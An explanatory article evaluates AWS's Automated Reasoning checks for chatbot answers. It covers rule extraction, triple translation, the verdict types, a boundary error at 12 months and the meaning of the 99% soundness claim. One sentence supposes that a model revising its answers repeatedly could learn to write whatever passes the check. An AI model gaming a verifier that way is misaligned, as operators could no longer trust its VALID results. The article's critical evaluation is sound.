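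*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) described the method and its first results. A revised version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example of an error that the solver caught but two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, missed. A chatbot tells a senior citizen with $35.40 that this is not enough to visit a park in the low season, when the ordinary senior price is $35.75. But the park also sells credits worth a dollar for 60 cents each. Using them reduces the senior discount, but a senior who buys 15 credits still pays only about $35.34 in total. The solver found this case because it searches every combination that the rules allow.

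### From the document to rules

The software splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic and writes variables and rules for them. Each variable has a name, a type and an English description. For example, `tenureMonths` is a whole number that counts the complete months an employee has worked. The software then merges variables with similar meanings and combines the rules from all the passages.

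The model can invent a rule, misread a condition or drop an exception. Working passage by passage can also separate a rule from an exception that appears elsewhere in the document. The merging step could also treat two different things as one.

Customers can review the rules before using them, but they don't have to. The software flags contradictory rules and generates example situations for the customer to accept or reject. It also links each rule to the sentences that support it, so that someone who can't read logic can compare the two. Reviewing the rules for a large document is a lot of work, since one 274-page document produced 1,467 of them.

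### From the answer to a formula

The second translation happens every time the chatbot answers. Language models turn the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and claims, which are what the answer asserts. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a full-time employee who has worked for 18 months and asks about parental leave. If the chatbot answers yes, the translation is:

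```
Premises:  isFullTime = true,  tenureMonths = 18
Claim:     eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

A model can assign the wrong value here, such as `tenureMonths = 2` for "2 years", especially if the variable's description doesn't mention the unit. It also can't translate a fact for which the rules have no variable. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the system may approve the claim. The system lists any text it could not translate, but this helps only if the customer's application processes the list.

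### Comparing three translations

To catch errors in the second translation, three language models each translate the same question and answer. Formulas that look different can mean the same thing, so the solver compares what they imply. For each combination of premises and claim, it counts how many of the three translations imply "if these premises hold, the claim holds". The count excludes any translation that contradicts the premises, because it would imply that statement whatever the claim was. The confidence score is this count divided by three.

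Suppose an employee writes "I've been here a year". Two of the three models translate this as `tenureMonths = 12` and the third as `tenureMonths = 1`, so the first reading gets a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default all three translations must agree, so the system gives no verdict on the answer. It returns both readings, with a situation in which they differ, and the application can ask the employee which one is right.

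Customers can lower the threshold to get more verdicts, but this raises the risk of wrong ones. The threshold is only a required level of agreement. Unlike the thresholds that *SCP-NL2TL* sets using examples with known answers, it does not limit how often the system accepts an error.

### The seven verdicts

| Verdict | When the system returns it | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises imply the claim | The claim follows from the document, if both translations are right |
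| INVALID | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false | The claim contradicts the document, if both translations are right |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | The answer omits a condition, or the rules leave the matter open |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules | Nothing about the claim; the question or the rules may contain a contradiction |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few translations agree | Nothing about the claim |
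| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy's variables cannot express some or all of the text | Nothing about that part of the text |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the rules exceed the processing limits | Nothing about the claim |

The system tests for IMPOSSIBLE before VALID because contradictory premises imply every claim, so any answer would otherwise pass as VALID. When an answer contains several claims, the overall verdict is the worst of the individual ones. The system does not block anything itself, so the customer's application must handle each verdict.

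### An employee with exactly 12 months

Suppose a handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months' service, and the first translation turns "at least" into "more than":

```
isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12    implies  eligible
isFullTime and tenureMonths <= 12   implies  not eligible
```

The second rule is necessary because the first covers only employees who qualify. Without it, the rules would not determine whether an employee with three months of service is eligible. The table shows the verdicts for a full-time employee with exactly 12 months of service.

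| Rules | "Yes, you are eligible" | "No, you are not eligible" |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules correct (`>= 12` and `< 12`) | VALID | INVALID |
| Only the first wrong rule | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
| Both wrong rules | INVALID | VALID |

With both wrong rules, the system returns INVALID when a chatbot correctly answers yes, along with the rule the answer supposedly broke. AWS recommends withholding the answer and giving the rule to the language model so that it can write a new answer. The model then writes that the employee is not eligible, and the system returns VALID. AWS recommends showing VALID answers to the user and keeping the supporting rules as proof.

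All three translations of "12 months" are correct, so the confidence score is 1.0, and the solver's reasoning is also correct. But `tenureMonths` counts only complete months, so every full-time employee in the thirteenth month of service would get the wrong answer.

AWS's documentation contains this slip. In *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, an example document requires "12+ months" of service, but the repaired rule requires more than 12. *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* has the same mismatch between a rule and the comment above it, although it also advises customers to preserve phrases like "at least". An earlier troubleshooting page, *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests*, correctly writes "1+ years" as `>= 1.0`. These rules are only illustrations, but they suggest how easily a reviewer can overlook the difference.

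Tests catch the error only if one of them concerns an employee with exactly 12 months. The examples in AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* use 3 and 24 months, where the right and wrong rules give the same verdicts, though AWS also advises customers to test boundary cases. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that since June 2026 the software can work out the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests. Without a test at 12 months, nothing would prompt the software to change these rules.

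### What the 99% measures

AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not name the data or the measure behind the figure in its title. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the figure to unambiguous translations.

The research paper reports soundness of over 99%, which is different from accuracy in the usual sense. It defines soundness as 1 minus the joint risk, which is the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals.

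An and colleagues measured it on 563 questions and answers about 59 documents, based on the existing ConditionalQA collection. Of the answers, 377 were correct. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a condition or reversing a yes or no. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the rules that the software extracted from the documents. The table compares the product with language models that judged the answers directly and with two research systems. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between repeated answers, and LINC translates text into logic.

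| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers confirmed, of 1,131 | Soundness | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, all three translators agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Amazon's checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 43.5% |
| Amazon's checks, one translator | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
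| One language model as judge, with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 37.4% |

With the default setting, the product confirmed only 14.9% of the correct answers. High soundness is also easier to reach when a system approves few answers. Approving 179 answers at random, as many as the product did, would have given a soundness of about 96.5%.

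An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a false approval can do real harm in a bank or a hospital, whereas the chatbot can revise an unconfirmed answer or pass the question to a person. They chose soundness because companies running chatbots want to know how many of their daily conversations will end in a false approval.

For someone who has just received a VALID verdict, the relevant error rate is the share of VALID verdicts that are wrong. In this test, that share was 5.6% (10 of 179). It depends on how often the chatbot errs. A third of the test answers were wrong, but if a chatbot were right 90% of the time and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 1.3% of VALID verdicts would be wrong.

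The evidence has other weaknesses. The altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make, as An and colleagues acknowledge. Because each example was run three times, the ten false approvals could come from as few as four examples. With a single translator, about 8% of the answers the product approved were wrong, about the same share as for the three judges, who used no solver.

The explanations that come with each verdict can reduce the number of unconfirmed answers. In a separate experiment with policies from six businesses, a language model used them to revise its answers over three rounds, and the share that the system judged VALID rose from 9% to 46%. Repeated revision could also lead a model to write whatever passes the check. However, on the 14 ConditionalQA questions that the documents do not answer, the system approved only one answer after up to ten rounds of revision,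 while the other methods tested approved between 9 and 14.

### Whether the translators err independently

AWS describes the translations as independent in the sense that each model produces its own. Their agreement would be strong evidence only if their errors were also statistically independent, meaning that a mistake by one model did not make another model more likely to make the same mistake.

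In the tests, the system with one translator approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, or 4.8%. If three translators each had this error rate and erred independently, all three would approve the same wrong answer in 0.048³, or about 0.011%, of cases, which is roughly 0.06 false approvals among the 558. The actual number was 10, about 160 times as many.

The rules, rather than the translators, may have caused some of the ten, and the published figures do not separate the two causes. The solver uses the same rules with all three translators' formulas, so an error in the rules, like the one about 12 months, affects all three. The translators also use the same variable descriptions, so a vague description can cause errors in all three translations. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. For example, five models invented 104 package names in common.

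Agreement among the three translators was only a moderately good sign that an approval was right. Requiring all three to agree removed 63% of the false approvals but also 47% of the correct ones.

### Correcting an airline's rules by hand

An and colleagues also examined how much human review helps, using the airline Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test cases, they compared the rules as first extracted with a version that people had corrected over several hours. The corrections raised the share of correct answers that were confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and reduced false approvals from two to none.

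Only 18 of the test cases were wrong answers, so a system that approved 15% of wrong answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of them. The reviewers had also used some of the test cases while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the cases were new.

In one error, the software extracted a rule and its exception without connecting them. An early passage in the document denies refunds to passengers who did not travel although their flight operated, but a later one allows refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denied them boarding. A question about denied boarding therefore got the verdict IMPOSSIBLE, which led the reviewers to the conflict. The wrong rules about 12 months would not produce this warning because they are consistent with each other.

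Other problems were in the policy itself. It says passengers may get a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether those who took the delayed flight also qualify. No translation method can resolve that ambiguity, so somebody at the airline has to decide.

### Documented limits and outside evaluation

The product works only in English. Numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to translate into formal logic without human review. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. AWS also says the checks do not detect off-topic answers or protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in the text it reads.

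Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of the product's accuracy. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), a paper on the security of code written by language models, repeats Amazon's soundness figure and adds that complex policies still need extensive human review. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment exactly because the altered version of ConditionalQA is not public. However, any AWS customer could test the service on a policy whose correct answers are already known.
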